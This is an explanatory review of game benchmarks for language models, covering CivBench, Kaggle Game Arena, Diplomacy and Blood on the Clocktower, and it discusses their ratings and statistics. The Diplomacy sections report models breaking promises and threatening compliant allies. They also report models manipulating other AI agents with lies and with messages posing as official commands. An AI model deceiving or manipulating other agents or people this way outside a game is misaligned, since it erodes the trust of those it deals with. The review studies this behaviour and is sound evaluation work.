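The other CivBench began with a saturated question set. In *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*, Wilkinson (2026) describes writing 3,497 multiple-choice questions about British law, parliamentary procedure and government guidance. GPT-5 scored 99.26%. Wilkinson, who builds AI for governments, concluded that the test measured recall and was little evidence of whether a model could help to govern. For the next attempt, Wilkinson turned a debugging connection in Civilization VI into a set of tools that a language model can call.

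Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) developed this into a benchmark, also titled *CivBench*. One model uses 76 tools to play against the game's built-in opponents. It moves each unit, chooses what each city builds, negotiates and ends the turn. A full game can take more than 300 turns and thousands of tool calls.

The model also has to request almost all of its information through tools. One tool returns a short overview of the turn, and another lists the model's units and any enemies near them. A third reports how close each civilization is to each of the six kinds of victory. Ordinary code writes these replies, so the same request in the same position always gets the same reply. A human player sees a map, notifications and moving armies without asking. Wilkinson calls this difference the sensorium effect, meaning that information a model doesn't request plays no part in its decisions.

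All models get the same playbook of more than 200 lines. It contains advice to check progress toward victory every 20 turns, suggested numbers of cities to have by certain dates, and instructions to write a diary entry each turn with plans for the next five to ten turns. Andrews and colleagues introduced it partly because only 4 of 19 earlier development runs had reached a natural end. The results therefore don't show how the same models would play without the playbook.

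Andrews and colleagues report 23 admissible runs from April 2026. A run was admissible if it used the fixed setup, reached an end and left complete records. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each played eight games, Gemini 3.1 Pro played six and Kimi-K2.5 played one. Nineteen games used a standard map at "Prince", the fourth of eight difficulty levels. The other four used a snowflake-shaped map where only a military victory was possible.

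The models won three games (two by Opus, one by Gemini), all through science victories on the standard map. These counts don't show which models play better, because equally good players would often differ this much by chance (p = 0.53). Andrews and colleagues call the study a pilot.

They also looked for other measures that might separate the models. Final scores and numbers of cities varied as much between runs of one model as between models. The best candidate was the share of the map explored by turn 100, with a p-value of 0.0065. But the usual correction for testing 13 measures, as they did, multiplies the p-value by 13, to about 0.08, so even this result may be luck.

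### Warnings that nobody read

With so few wins, the records of what the models did are more useful than the results. Despite the playbook, the models checked progress toward victory only once every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, the victory tool would have shown the rival's threat at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of them, the model never used the tool during those 20 turns. This happened in four of GPT-5.4's eight defeats, three of Opus's six and one of Gemini's five.

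The timing of the checks explains much of this. A model that checks every 50 turns, regardless of events, will miss a given 20-turn period 60% of the time. The observed 40% corresponds to checks about 33 turns apart. So the models were about as careful near the end as they had been earlier, and Andrews and colleagues also find no rise in monitoring late in the game.

The other 12 defeats matter as much, because the model checked in those games and still lost. It may have checked too late, misread the danger or had no means of stopping the rival. A single check in 20 turns is enough for a game to count as checked. Better monitoring might have saved some of the eight games without a check, but the experiment can't show how many.

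The models followed some of the playbook's other advice quite well. It recommends four or five cities by turn 100, and Opus and GPT-5.4 averaged 4.67, while Gemini averaged 4. Founding cities is part of ordinary play, since a new settler needs orders, but nothing on a quiet turn prompts a model to check whether France is about to win.

In Wilkinson's best-known example, the model had strong trade, alliances on its borders and a diplomatic victory within reach, but French culture had been spreading across the map for about a hundred turns. By the time the model detected this, it had no peaceful way to stop a French culture victory. On turn 305 it used two nuclear weapons on the French city of Toulouse, but France still won by a different kind of victory.

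Wilkinson writes that every countermeasure the model tried before the bombs was broken, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from the model and how much from the tools. A single game also can't show how often such things happen, but it does show the difference between discovering a problem late and making a bad decision about it. A model that had looked fifty turns earlier could have chosen among several responses, though we can't tell from this game whether it would have chosen well.

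### Measuring the knowing–doing gap

For a more systematic test, Andrews and colleagues took concrete commitments from the diary entries, such as "Found second city" or "Check victory progress", and checked whether the model had carried them out within ten turns. Their score, RAG@10 (for "Reflection–Action Gap"), is the fraction of commitments the model completed, with partly completed ones counting as half. Despite the name, a higher score means a smaller gap.

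Opus scored 48.2%, GPT-5.4 63.2% and Gemini 65.8%. Allowing twenty turns instead of ten raised the overall score only from 57.7% to 63.4%, and the models still hadn't carried out 27.5% of their commitments at all.

This is one of the few direct measurements of the knowing–doing gap in a long game, but it probably overstates the problem because it counts sensible changes of plan as failures. For example, a model that planned to found a city but then saw enemy soldiers on the site was right to wait. "Check victory progress" is better evidence because the tool is always available and rivals cannot block its use.

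Models with higher follow-through scores also didn't win more often. Opus kept the fewest of its commitments and won two of the three games. With only three games, that may well be chance, but it is a reason not to treat the score as a measure of good play.

The sample is also small, with 142 commitments from 27 diary entries. Andrews and colleagues chose the entries to cover different stages of the game, not at random. The published error margins are too narrow because they don't account for the tendency of commitments from the same entry to succeed or fail together. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the models had kept the commitments. Its judgments seem sound, since one of the researchers independently labeled 100 of the commitments and agreed with Haiku on 92. Any bias Haiku had toward Opus, a related model, did not give Opus the best score.

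### Delegated and direct control

The two benchmarks test different abilities. Civilization V CivBench gives the model a report every turn that includes each player's progress toward victory, so the model doesn't have to remember to request this information, though it can still ignore it. Because control of units is delegated, the model also can't lose by leaving a city undefended while moving thirty other units. Delegated control therefore comes closer to testing only strategic judgment, the ability to decide what the civilization should try to do given a summary of its situation.

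A model that controls the game directly must also find information, carry out plans and remember unfinished tasks. This is closer to what companies ask of AI agents, and it allows a knowing–doing gap to appear. It also makes a defeat harder to explain, because the model may have chosen a bad strategy or failed to carry out a good one, for example by never building the spaceship.

Both arrangements still place a harness between the model and the game. In Civilization V, a model has to guess what setting "offense" to 75 will make the tactical module do, so its rating partly reflects its skill with obscure settings. In Civilization VI, the tools mark urgent threats, list possible targets and comment on which victories are realistic. Andrews and colleagues haven't tested how the models would play with plainer tool replies.

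Delegation has a clear advantage in precision. Up to six language-model entries can share one game of Civilization V, and the unmodified AI and Null give the ratings fixed reference points. The connection to Civilization VI allows only one model per game, and each run costs $31 to $229. At that price, the 60 games that some models needed for a stable rating in Civilization V would cost roughly $1,900 to $13,700 per model. (A third project named CivBench, which limits its matches to 200 turns, reports spending $1,200 on one match with Claude Opus 4.6.) Civilization VI CivBench also has no simple scripted player that uses the same tools, so it is hard to say whether three wins in 23 games is poor or respectable.

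Kimi-K2.5 is the only model that both groups tested, and it played only one game of Civilization VI, which it lost. To measure how much direct control lowers a model's performance, researchers would need to run the same model with and without it in the same version of the game, for enough games to produce a stable rating.

The benchmarks could also stop being useful in different ways. A strong model might eventually win every game against Civilization VI's built-in opponents. The benchmark's designers could then raise the difficulty, and they have already prepared a scenario at "Immortal", the second-highest level, though they haven't reported results for it. Leaks are a less obvious risk. Andrews and colleagues have published complete records of the games, which lets other researchers check every result, as they can with a public question set. But each scenario starts from the same saved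 map, so a future model could learn from those records where the best land lies and which neighbor attacks first. Civilization V CivBench generates its maps with a script, so a model can't memorize the land in advance.

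## Kaggle Game Arena: chess, poker and Werewolf

Civilization games are so long and expensive that neither CivBench could collect many results per model. Game Arena, the platform from Google DeepMind and Kaggle, uses shorter games that models can play thousands of times. Its September 2026 technical report covers chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game in which some players lie about who they are. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested eleven models that were current in February 2026, without tools or web search. All eleven played chess, ten played poker and eight played Werewolf.

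### Chess without a list of legal moves

On each turn, the model gets the current position in a standard notation, all the moves so far and an instruction to play its strongest move. It doesn't get a list of legal moves. If it proposes an illegal move, the harness sends back only a notice that the move was illegal and a prompt for another. A model that still hasn't proposed a legal move after three retries loses the game.

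Gemini 3 Pro came first with a rating of 1325, followed by Gemini 3 Flash (1297) and OpenAI's o3 (1009) and GPT-5.2 (933). Claude Opus 4.5 was rated 236, on a scale where the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, is set at 0.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, to estimate each side's chances after every move and see where games were won and lost. The models were roughly level in the opening, and the gaps between them grew in the middle of the game. Illegal moves also came mostly later in the game. The best-performing Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game after illegal moves, while the weakest models needed more than five and often more than ten, with only 10–20% of them in the first half of the game. A common illegal move left the model's own king in check.

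Memory probably explains the even start. Published games cover the common openings so thoroughly that a model can recall good moves, but by move 30 the position is usually new. All the models also preferred the same opening, the Sicilian Defense, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran a second version in which each game starts from one of 20 popular openings, after each side has made one move. The ranking hardly changed, so it doesn't depend on the Sicilian. But those 20 openings are among the best documented in chess, so the second version is a weak test of how models play in unfamiliar positions.

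Each pair of models plays 40 games, 20 with each color. At a 50% win rate, the standard error is 7.9 percentage points and the 95% margin is about ±15 points, though draws narrow it somewhat. A model that scores 60% against another may therefore just have been lucky. The overall ratings are more reliable because each is based on 400 games against ten opponents, but the 95% interval for Gemini 3 Pro still runs from 1217 to 1428.

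### Poker with every deal played twice

The poker test uses heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. Two players each get two private cards, share up to five public ones and can bet any amount up to all their chips. Each player starts every hand with chips worth 100 times the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.

An episode lasts 100 hands. Chips reset after each hand, so losing one doesn't leave a model with fewer chips for the next, but it can still use what it has learned about its opponent. The model sees the full history of earlier hands, including the private cards of a player who folded. It is prompted to play close to the theoretical optimum and to deviate when it spots a weakness. Professional players advised on the prompt.

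Luck matters far more in poker than in chess, because a weak player with good cards will often win a hand and a strong player can lose for hours. To reduce the effect of luck, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues replay every 100-hand sequence with the seats and cards swapped.

Suppose model A gets two aces against model B's two kings and wins 40 big blinds. In the replay, B holds the aces and wins 30, so A is ahead by 10 over the two hands. Each model has held the aces once, which cancels out the advantage of holding them and leaves the difference in how the two models bet. The advantage doesn't cancel completely, because the models make different choices in the replay and form different impressions of each other.

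Even with this correction, a pairing needs 20,000 hands (10,000 deals, each played twice), so each model plays 180,000 hands in total. GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, with a 95% interval from 40 to 54. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of hands. With only 40 hands, the same as the number of chess games per pair, it would have been about ±470, ten times GPT-5.2's win rate, instead of ±7.

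GPT-5 mini finished last, losing 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands, more than if it had folded every hand. A player who always folds loses half a big blind and a full big blind on alternate hands, or 75 big blinds per 100 hands.

### Werewolf and its hidden roles

Each game of Werewolf has eight players. Two are werewolves, who know each other's identity, and six are on the village's side, namely a Seer, a Doctor and four Villagers without special powers. Each night, the werewolves choose someone to eliminate, the Doctor protects one player and the Seer learns one player's role. Each day, the survivors give at most two rounds of speeches about what happened, then vote on whom to exile. The village wins by exiling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they equal the village's remaining players in number.

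The usual rules of Werewolf favor the village, because the Seer can reveal itself immediately and the Doctor can then protect it every night. In 500 trial games in which Gemini 3 Pro controlled all eight players, the village won 73.4%. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues changed the rules so that the Doctor cannot protect itself, or the same player two nights in a row. They also made tied votes eliminate nobody and rotated the speaking order. Under these rules the village won 56.7% of the trial games, although a different model might produce a different balance.

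One player has limited influence on an eight-player game, and its role also affects its chances of winning, so the test needed 31,472 games. With seats shared equally, each model is the Seer in about 3,900 games, which gives its win rate in that role a margin of error of ±1.6 percentage points. With 1,000 games in total, the margin would be almost ±9 points.

Small samples can also create false patterns. In the full results, no three models formed a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues drew random samples of 1,000 games, they found about two such cycles per sample.

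Simpler measures of good play, such as how long important roles survive and how often a player votes for the person who is exiled, barely distinguished the models. A player may sacrifice itself for its team or vote with the majority to hide what it knows, so a seemingly wrong move can be good play, and the result of the game is a better guide than any single move.

### A different winner at the poker table

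Eight models played all three games:

| Model | Chess (Elo) | Poker (big blinds per 100 hands) | Werewolf (equilibrium rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 | +0.10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 | −0.36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | −1.12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | −1.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | −3.67% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 | −5.23% |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | −5.28% |
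| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | −6.78% |

Gemini 3 Pro led in chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker. Across these eight models, the rank correlation is 0.02 between chess and poker and 0.62 between chess and Werewolf. Eight models are too few to measure either correlation well, but a single ranking for "strategy" would clearly have hidden large differences between games. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes poker as a test of risk management, in contrast to the reasoning that chess requires, and Gemini 3 Pro looks too cautious. It folded 43.8% of the time when the opponent opened with a raise, more than any other model.

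Averages also hide uneven results across opponents in poker. Grok 4 came third in the full field of ten, behind GPT-5.2 and o3, but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini and made most of its profit from a few weak opponents. A ranking by number of opponents beaten would probably put it lower.

GPT-5 mini's losses had a large effect on the other models' poker results. Poker is zero-sum, and the six profitable models won a combined 139 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5 mini lost 95, equal to 68% of that total. Its average opponent won 95 from it, which added about 10.5 to that opponent's overall result across nine pairings. Only 12 big blinds separate Claude Opus 4.5, in fourth place, from Gemini 3 Flash, in sixth, so leaving GPT-5 mini out could reorder the middle of the table if some opponents won much more from it than others.

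GPT-5 mini still won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. If each 100-hand episode counts as a match, they played 200, and 65% is more than four standard errors above an even result. GPT-5 mini may have won because it raised 98% of the time when it acted first, and Gemini 3 Pro folded to raises more than any other model. Against opponents that called or raised back, GPT-5 mini lost chips on its weak hands.

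### What a copy of Rock does to Paper

A rating based on average results depends on which players are in the pool. For example, if three rock-paper-scissors players always choose Rock, Paper and Scissors respectively, each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three score 50%.

Now a fourth player joins who also always chooses Rock, and the other three play as before. Paper beats both Rocks and loses to Scissors, so its score rises to 67%. Scissors loses to both Rocks and beats only Paper, so its score drops to 33%. Each Rock scores 50%, with a win, a loss and a draw. A Bradley–Terry fit to these results puts Paper about 180 Elo points above Scissors, even though Scissors beats Paper every time.

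Real leaderboards often contain near-copies because companies release several versions of a model. The current Game Arena table includes five successive versions of Gemini Flash. If they share a weakness, a model that exploits it gains an advantage against all five.

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy from game theory, which treats evaluation as a game with three players. One player chooses a test question, and the other two each choose a model to answer it. The first player wants a question that separates the two models, and each of the others wants their model to give the better answer. The ratings come from an equilibrium of this game, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

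In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each move a third of the time. If a copy of Rock is added, the two Rocks share that third. Paper and Scissors still score 50% against the equilibrium mix, so the copy has no effect. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) calls this property clone invariance and notes that it lets evaluators include all their data without first removing duplicates.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on 17 models and 500 questions, then added copies of questions on which the leader, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. It fell well down the Elo ranking after 250 additions but stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even after 500. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged the answers, so its first place is weak evidence that it was the best model, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the two rating methods.

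Clone-invariant ratings still depend on which strategies are in the pool. A player with a new strategy that beats both Paper and Scissors would change the equilibrium, and therefore the ratings.

### Rating each role in Werewolf

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues adapt this method to Werewolf by replacing the questions with roles. Let v(A, r) be model A's win rate in role r. When models A and B meet in that role, the payoffs are:

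- v(A, r) − v(B, r) for the player who chose A
- v(B, r) − v(A, r) for the player who chose B
- |v(A, r) − v(B, r)| for the player who chose the role

The role player therefore looks for roles in which the models differ. Suppose A wins 62% of its games as a Villager and B wins 59%, but A wins only 40% as the Seer and B wins 50%. There are four Villagers for every Seer, so A has the higher average over these two roles, 57.6% against 57.2%. The role player would choose the Seer, where B leads by ten points, over the Villager, where A leads by three.

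A model's rating is its average result against the opponent-role pairs that occur in the equilibrium, so it can be split into a contribution from each role. The Seer role lowered the ratings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, perhaps because the models had trouble sharing what they knew without attracting suspicion. GPT-5 mini's contribution was negative in every role.

The percentages are hard to interpret on their own. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues adjust the win rates before solving for the equilibrium, so that noisy differences count for less. A rating of −6.78% therefore doesn't mean GPT-5 mini won 6.78 percentage points fewer games. Even the best model ends up close to zero, because no player can gain by deviating from an equilibrium.

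Ordinary Elo ratings put the eight models in the same order as the Werewolf method did. The method's benefits are its breakdown by role and a clearer separation among the leading models. It may not be fully protected against clones, however. A game can have several equilibria, and Liu and colleagues found that the standard way of choosing one, by maximum entropy, is still affected by copies. They developed a modified entropy that counts copies as one option. The Werewolf method uses a maximum-entropy rule, but its description doesn't mention that modification.

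### No ceiling, and no floor

Google launched Kaggle Game Arena in August 2025 with *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which presents the platform partly as an answer to benchmark saturation. An announcement quoted in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* called it an "objective & evergreen benchmark".

Chess results since then support the claim. Gemini 3 Flash came second in the February group, but in the November 2026 ratings in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* it is twelfth with 1215, and Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1648. By the Elo formula, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 92% against Gemini 3 Flash, so the test had plenty of room left for better players.

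Other games besides tic-tac-toe also have a maximum level of skill. The arena now includes checkers, in which perfect play by both sides always leads to a draw, and Four in a Row, in which the player who starts can always win. Two perfect players who took turns starting would draw every game of checkers and each win half their games of Four in a Row. Their ratings would be equal, and no later model could do better against them. The top three models are only 56 points apart in checkers, compared with 211 in chess. That might be an early sign of the limit, or the three may just be similarly good at checkers.

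A relative rating also doesn't show how good the best player is. A table that runs from 0 to 1325 could come from eleven beginners or from a mix of grandmasters and amateurs. To give the chess ratings an outside reference, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had models play Stockfish at several reduced skill levels that are rated on a public list of chess programs. If a model scores 60% against a level rated 1500 and 40% against one rated 1650, its rating on that list would be about 1575.

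This calibration is approximate and becomes unreliable for models outside the range of the levels. It also covers only chess. Some poker programs beat top professionals, but none took part in the tournament. Werewolf has no standard program to compare with, so Gemini 3 Pro's first place doesn't show whether it would do well against people.

### Thirty-nine models and six retirements

The current leaderboard in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* ranks 39 models on ten equally weighted games. These still include chess and poker, along with others such as checkers, bargaining and a team word game, but not Werewolf. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424, followed by Gemini 4 Argon (361), Claude Fable 5.2 (356) and GPT-6 Astra (313).

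Models with nearly equal overall ratings can have different strengths. In the first release, which had 23 models, Claude Opus 5 was rated 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol 243. Opus 5 won their matches in every board game except chess, while GPT-5.6 Sol won at poker and bargaining. After 16 more models joined, the two ratings were 248 and 222. The new opponents may have caused the change, but the team also retested eight models in a revised harness, so the cause is uncertain.

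Running all this cost $1.44 million, 72.5% of it for poker. It would have cost $3.81 million if every pair of models had played the maximum number of games. To reduce the number of games, a scheduler estimates after each batch the confidence that one model is stronger than the other. A pair keeps its full quota of games up to 95% confidence. Above that, the quota shrinks, to 78% of the full number at 98% confidence and 49% at 99%. Evenly matched pairs therefore play almost all their games, and one-sided pairings end early. In a replay of an earlier chess tournament, this method needed 1,462 games instead of 6,120 and produced almost the same ranking.

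Retired models are a harder problem, because nobody can run new games against a model after its company withdraws it. The current table includes only five of the eleven models from the February chess test, and it omits the winner, Gemini 3 Pro. Six of the 39 models, including o3 and GPT-5 mini, were retired in October 2026. As a result, 293 of the 6,972 possible combinations of model pair and game were never played.

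To keep the scale steady, *Schedule, Rank, Profile* fixes the average rating of 15 unchanged older models at 165.5. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating implies that it would score about 82% against an average member of that group. But as those 15 models are retired, new models will be linked to them only through shared opponents, and each additional link adds uncertainty to the comparison.

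## Diplomacy and Blood on the Clocktower: games decided by talk

Diplomacy and Blood on the Clocktower give talk a larger role than Game Arena's Werewolf, where players get at most two rounds of speeches a day. Players can also make deals or plan a lie in private. Both games therefore test persuasion and deception, but a player's result also depends on how competent and gullible the others are.

### Seven powers and no dice

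Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe before the First World War. Seven players each run a great power, such as France, Turkey or Russia. The map has 34 supply centers, which support armies and fleets, and a player who controls 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. The game uses no dice, and an attack succeeds if more units back it than oppose it, so one army can't push out another without support.

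That support often has to come from a rival. Suppose an English army holds Belgium, and France wants to attack it from Burgundy. If a German army next to Belgium supports the attack, France has two against one and succeeds. France and Germany can agree on this in private, but the agreement doesn't bind Germany, which may use its army to attack Burgundy instead.

Nobody can write an answer key for that position, because attacking Belgium is right if Germany keeps its word and possibly disastrous if it doesn't. Germany's choice depends partly on what France has said and done in earlier years.

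In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, a system built only to play Diplomacy. It combined a small language model with a planning program, learned from human games and played at a human level. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) cites a later analysis that attributes Cicero's success mainly to its strategy rather than its communication. Winning at Diplomacy is therefore weak evidence that a system is persuasive.

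Talk also predicts only a small part of people's success. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) labeled messages from human games by tactic, such as apologizing or building rapport. Discussing concrete moves was the best predictor of gaining supply centers, with a correlation of 0.24, or about 6% of the variation. Even this figure may overstate the effect of talk, because players who are doing well may have more to negotiate about.

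### A harness for general models

Duffy and colleagues built a harness that lets general language models play full Diplomacy without special training. It describes the map in text, listing each unit's legal moves, the neighboring territories, and the nearest enemies and supply centers with the routes to them. The model also sees its goals, its private diary and its own rating of each relationship, from "Enemy" to "Ally".

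In the benchmark, each negotiation phase has three rounds, in which all players send public or private messages at the same time. Each model then writes a private summary. Under the prompts printed in the preprint, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), this summary should include the moves the model has agreed to and whether it intends to carry them out. The prompts also include a warning that the model won't see the full conversation when it writes its orders. If a model replies too late or gives an invalid order, the harness tries again and, if that fails, orders the unit to hold (stay where it is).

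The model under test always plays France, and Devstral-Small, a small open-weight model, plays the other six powers. Each model plays 20 games, which stop in 1925 at the latest. The score is

Score = years survived + supply centers + years left if the model wins

The published scores imply that years count from 1900. France starts with three centers, so it scores 28 if it survives to 1925 without gaining any. A win in 1920 with 18 centers gives 25 + 18 + 5 = 48.

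Of the 12 models scored in the preprint, OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 ± 3.1, followed by Kimi-K2 with 40.6 ± 3.7. Gemma 3 12B came last with 29.4, barely above the score France gets for surviving with its original centers. The top six are within 3.1 points of each other, so 20 games are enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but not to rank the leaders. All 12 models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

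Duffy and colleagues' conclusion that larger models play better is roughly true, but Llama-3.3-70B scored higher than a Qwen3 model more than three times its size, and OpenAI hasn't published the size of o3. The scores correlate at 0.65 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two replies is better. With 12 models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.89.

Using Devstral-Small as the opponent in every game makes the scores comparable. Anyone can download it, so no company can retire it as OpenAI retired o3. But the benchmark measures how well a model exploits Devstral-Small, which may differ from how well it would negotiate with a stronger player.

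The prompts also have a large effect. Devstral-Small's record as France improved from three wins in ten games to nine in ten with prompts that strongly discouraged holding, which is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.02). The benchmark uses plainer prompts, but even these include the instruction to "expand aggressively".

To find out how much talk matters, Duffy and colleagues had o3 and Kimi-K2 play again without messages. o3's lead grew from 0.65 points to 3.1. They suggest that o3's good relationships had made it reluctant to attack its allies. Only the second lead is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two leads differ. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 2.8 points for the 2.45-point increase, so chance could easily explain it. The design is still useful because, with enough games, it can separate negotiation from planning.

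### Broken promises

Duffy and colleagues also tracked how often four models broke their promises over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o looked for promises in the model's messages and, if there were several, kept the one it was most confident about. A second copy compared the promise with the model's next orders and decided whether the model had kept it. The table gives the share of promises broken:

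| Model | Defense | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as strategic, with models keeping promises that require little of them and breaking those that would limit their freedom. Lack of skill could produce the same pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and many models order their units to hold more than half the time. To keep a promise of support, a model has to write a complicated order correctly, and models often get these orders wrong. The judge is instructed to count a failure to act as a broken promise, so a model that tries to help an ally but gets the order wrong can be counted as breaking its promise.

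The neutrality column is better evidence of betrayal, because breaking a promise of neutrality usually requires an attack. Kimi-K2 broke these promises almost three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also broke more promises overall (51.2% against 35.2%). Its larger share of joint-attack promises explains only a small part of that gap, since with Gemini's mix of promises its overall rate would still be about 48%.

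Even a model that attacks after promising peace may not have lied. It may have meant the promise and then seen an opportunity, or left the promise out of its summary. The private summaries could help distinguish these cases, since the model is asked to state in them whether it intends to keep its agreements. But the judge is given only the promises and the orders, so the published rates measure unreliability, not deception.

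Duffy and colleagues checked the judge by running GPT-4o at three randomness settings on 50 messages. The runs agreed 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.5. Kappa is (po − pe)/(1 − pe), where po is the observed agreement and pe is the agreement expected by chance, which works out to 68% here. The check shows only that GPT-4o is fairly consistent with itself, since all three runs could make the same mistake.

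Li and colleagues ran a better check on their judge by comparing its labels with those of three human experts on 128 messages. Agreement was moderate on average, and better than that of crowd workers. But the judge's task was easier, because a reader can recognize an apology from the message alone, while a false promise may look exactly like a sincere one.

In some games, models seem to treat weak and strong opponents differently. As France, Kimi-K2 threatened an Italy played by Devstral-Small with "war with a French boot on your throat", then invaded even though Italy had complied with its demands. In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and gave Constantinople to o3 in exchange for a ceasefire, but o3 later eliminated it. Duffy and colleagues suggest that Kimi-K2 assesses its opponents' strength and adapts. But much else differed between the two games, including the country Kimi-K2 played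 and its military position.

### Replaying one moment

Duffy and colleagues developed Critical State Analysis to make such comparisons fairly. They save a position from a game and replay a single phase from it 30 to 120 times, then do the same with one thing changed, such as the prompt.

Whole games don't allow this comparison, because they diverge. If a new prompt leads France to attack Germany in 1902, the map, alliances and grudges will all be different by 1910, and nobody can tell which later results came from the prompt and which from luck. When every replay starts with the same units and history, only the deliberate change and the models' randomness can cause a difference. Each replay also uses about an eightieth of the tokens of a full game, so 120 replays use about as many tokens as one and a half games.

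The researchers used this method to test persuasion, starting from a saved position in which all of Turkey's rivals regard it as an enemy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1-mini took turns playing Turkey. They were told which persuasion technique to use, and tried each one 20 times. Mistral-Small played every other power. An attempt succeeded if another power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy.

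Lies succeeded 11% of the time. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which had almost no effect. Messages that posed as official commands succeeded 31% of the time, which Duffy and colleagues consider a warning for systems in which AI agents deal with each other. However, the messages were tested only on Mistral-Small, so the experiment shows the weaknesses of one small model.

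The success measure is also limited because it records what a power calls Turkey after one round of talks, not whether that power then stops attacking. A player could call Turkey "Unfriendly" instead of "Enemy" and still invade. Replaying one phase makes results comparable, as a fixed question does, but it can't show effects that appear later in the game, such as whether a lie that works in 1920 loses Turkey an ally in 1922.

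### A conspiracy with a Demon

Blood on the Clocktower resembles Werewolf but has more roles and less reliable information. As in Werewolf, only the evil players know who their teammates are, and the players vote each day on whom to execute. The Demon, who leads the evil team, kills someone each night, and the good team wins by executing the Demon. Most roles have a special power. For example, the Investigator gets a clue about who is evil, and the Undertaker learns the role of an executed player. Good players also receive some false information, because of evil players' powers or the rules themselves.

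Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, spent about $20,000 on the harness and matches, and ranked models on 386 games. In each game, copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first, about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. By the Elo formula, Astra would win 92% of games between the two.

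In one game, Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator. An evil teammate whose power didn't depend on staying alive whispered "I'm expendable" and proposed that the Demon accuse it. The good team, played by Claude Opus 5.5, executed the teammate. The real Undertaker then confirmed that the dead player had been evil. This made the Demon the most trusted player in the game, and the evil team won.

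Another game depended on the Saint, a good player whose execution makes evil win at once. Opus 5.5 played evil against Opus 4.6. The good players had found the Demon, but another evil player could take over as Demon if the first one died. That player joined the attack on the Demon and proposed that the players execute the Saint next if the game didn't end after the Demon's execution. The Saint, convinced that the game would end, called this a "fair deal".

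Both plans required teammates to coordinate a lie and anticipate what the other side would infer from it, but they covered only a day or two. Patel considers the newer models much better at long-term coherence but still limited in long-range strategy and reasoning. The Saint's agreement also shows how much a bluff's success depends on who hears it. The standard list of roles includes one that can replace a dead Demon, so a careful Saint would have known that the game could continue for another reason.

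### Good at lying or good at noticing

A win rate that combines both teams can hide which of the two skills a model has. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language summary of Patel's results, reports that OpenAI's advantage comes when playing for the good team, where its models are more skeptical of isolated evidence. It reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are nearly equal on the evil team.

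An independent project, Clocktower Radio, publishes separate win rates for 27 earlier models. Good won 60% of its 1,560 games, so a model that wins half its games as evil is doing better than average. Six of the models show how different the profiles can be:

| Model | Rating | Wins as good | Wins as evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1737 ± 72 | 83% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1712 ± 73 | 69% | 62% |
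| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1684 ± 77 | 67% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 (low) | 1681 ± 53 | 79% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1617 ± 70 | 66% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1218 ± 93 | 13% | 37% |

MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Kimi K2.6 have nearly equal ratings, but MiMo seems better at finding liars and Kimi at lying. This difference is suggestive but not certain, because models played an average of only about 58 games per side, and each win rate has a standard error of roughly five to seven percentage points. Across all 27 models, win rates range from 13% to 83% on the good team and from 17% to 63% on the evil team, so models may differ more in how well they detect lies than in how well they tell them.

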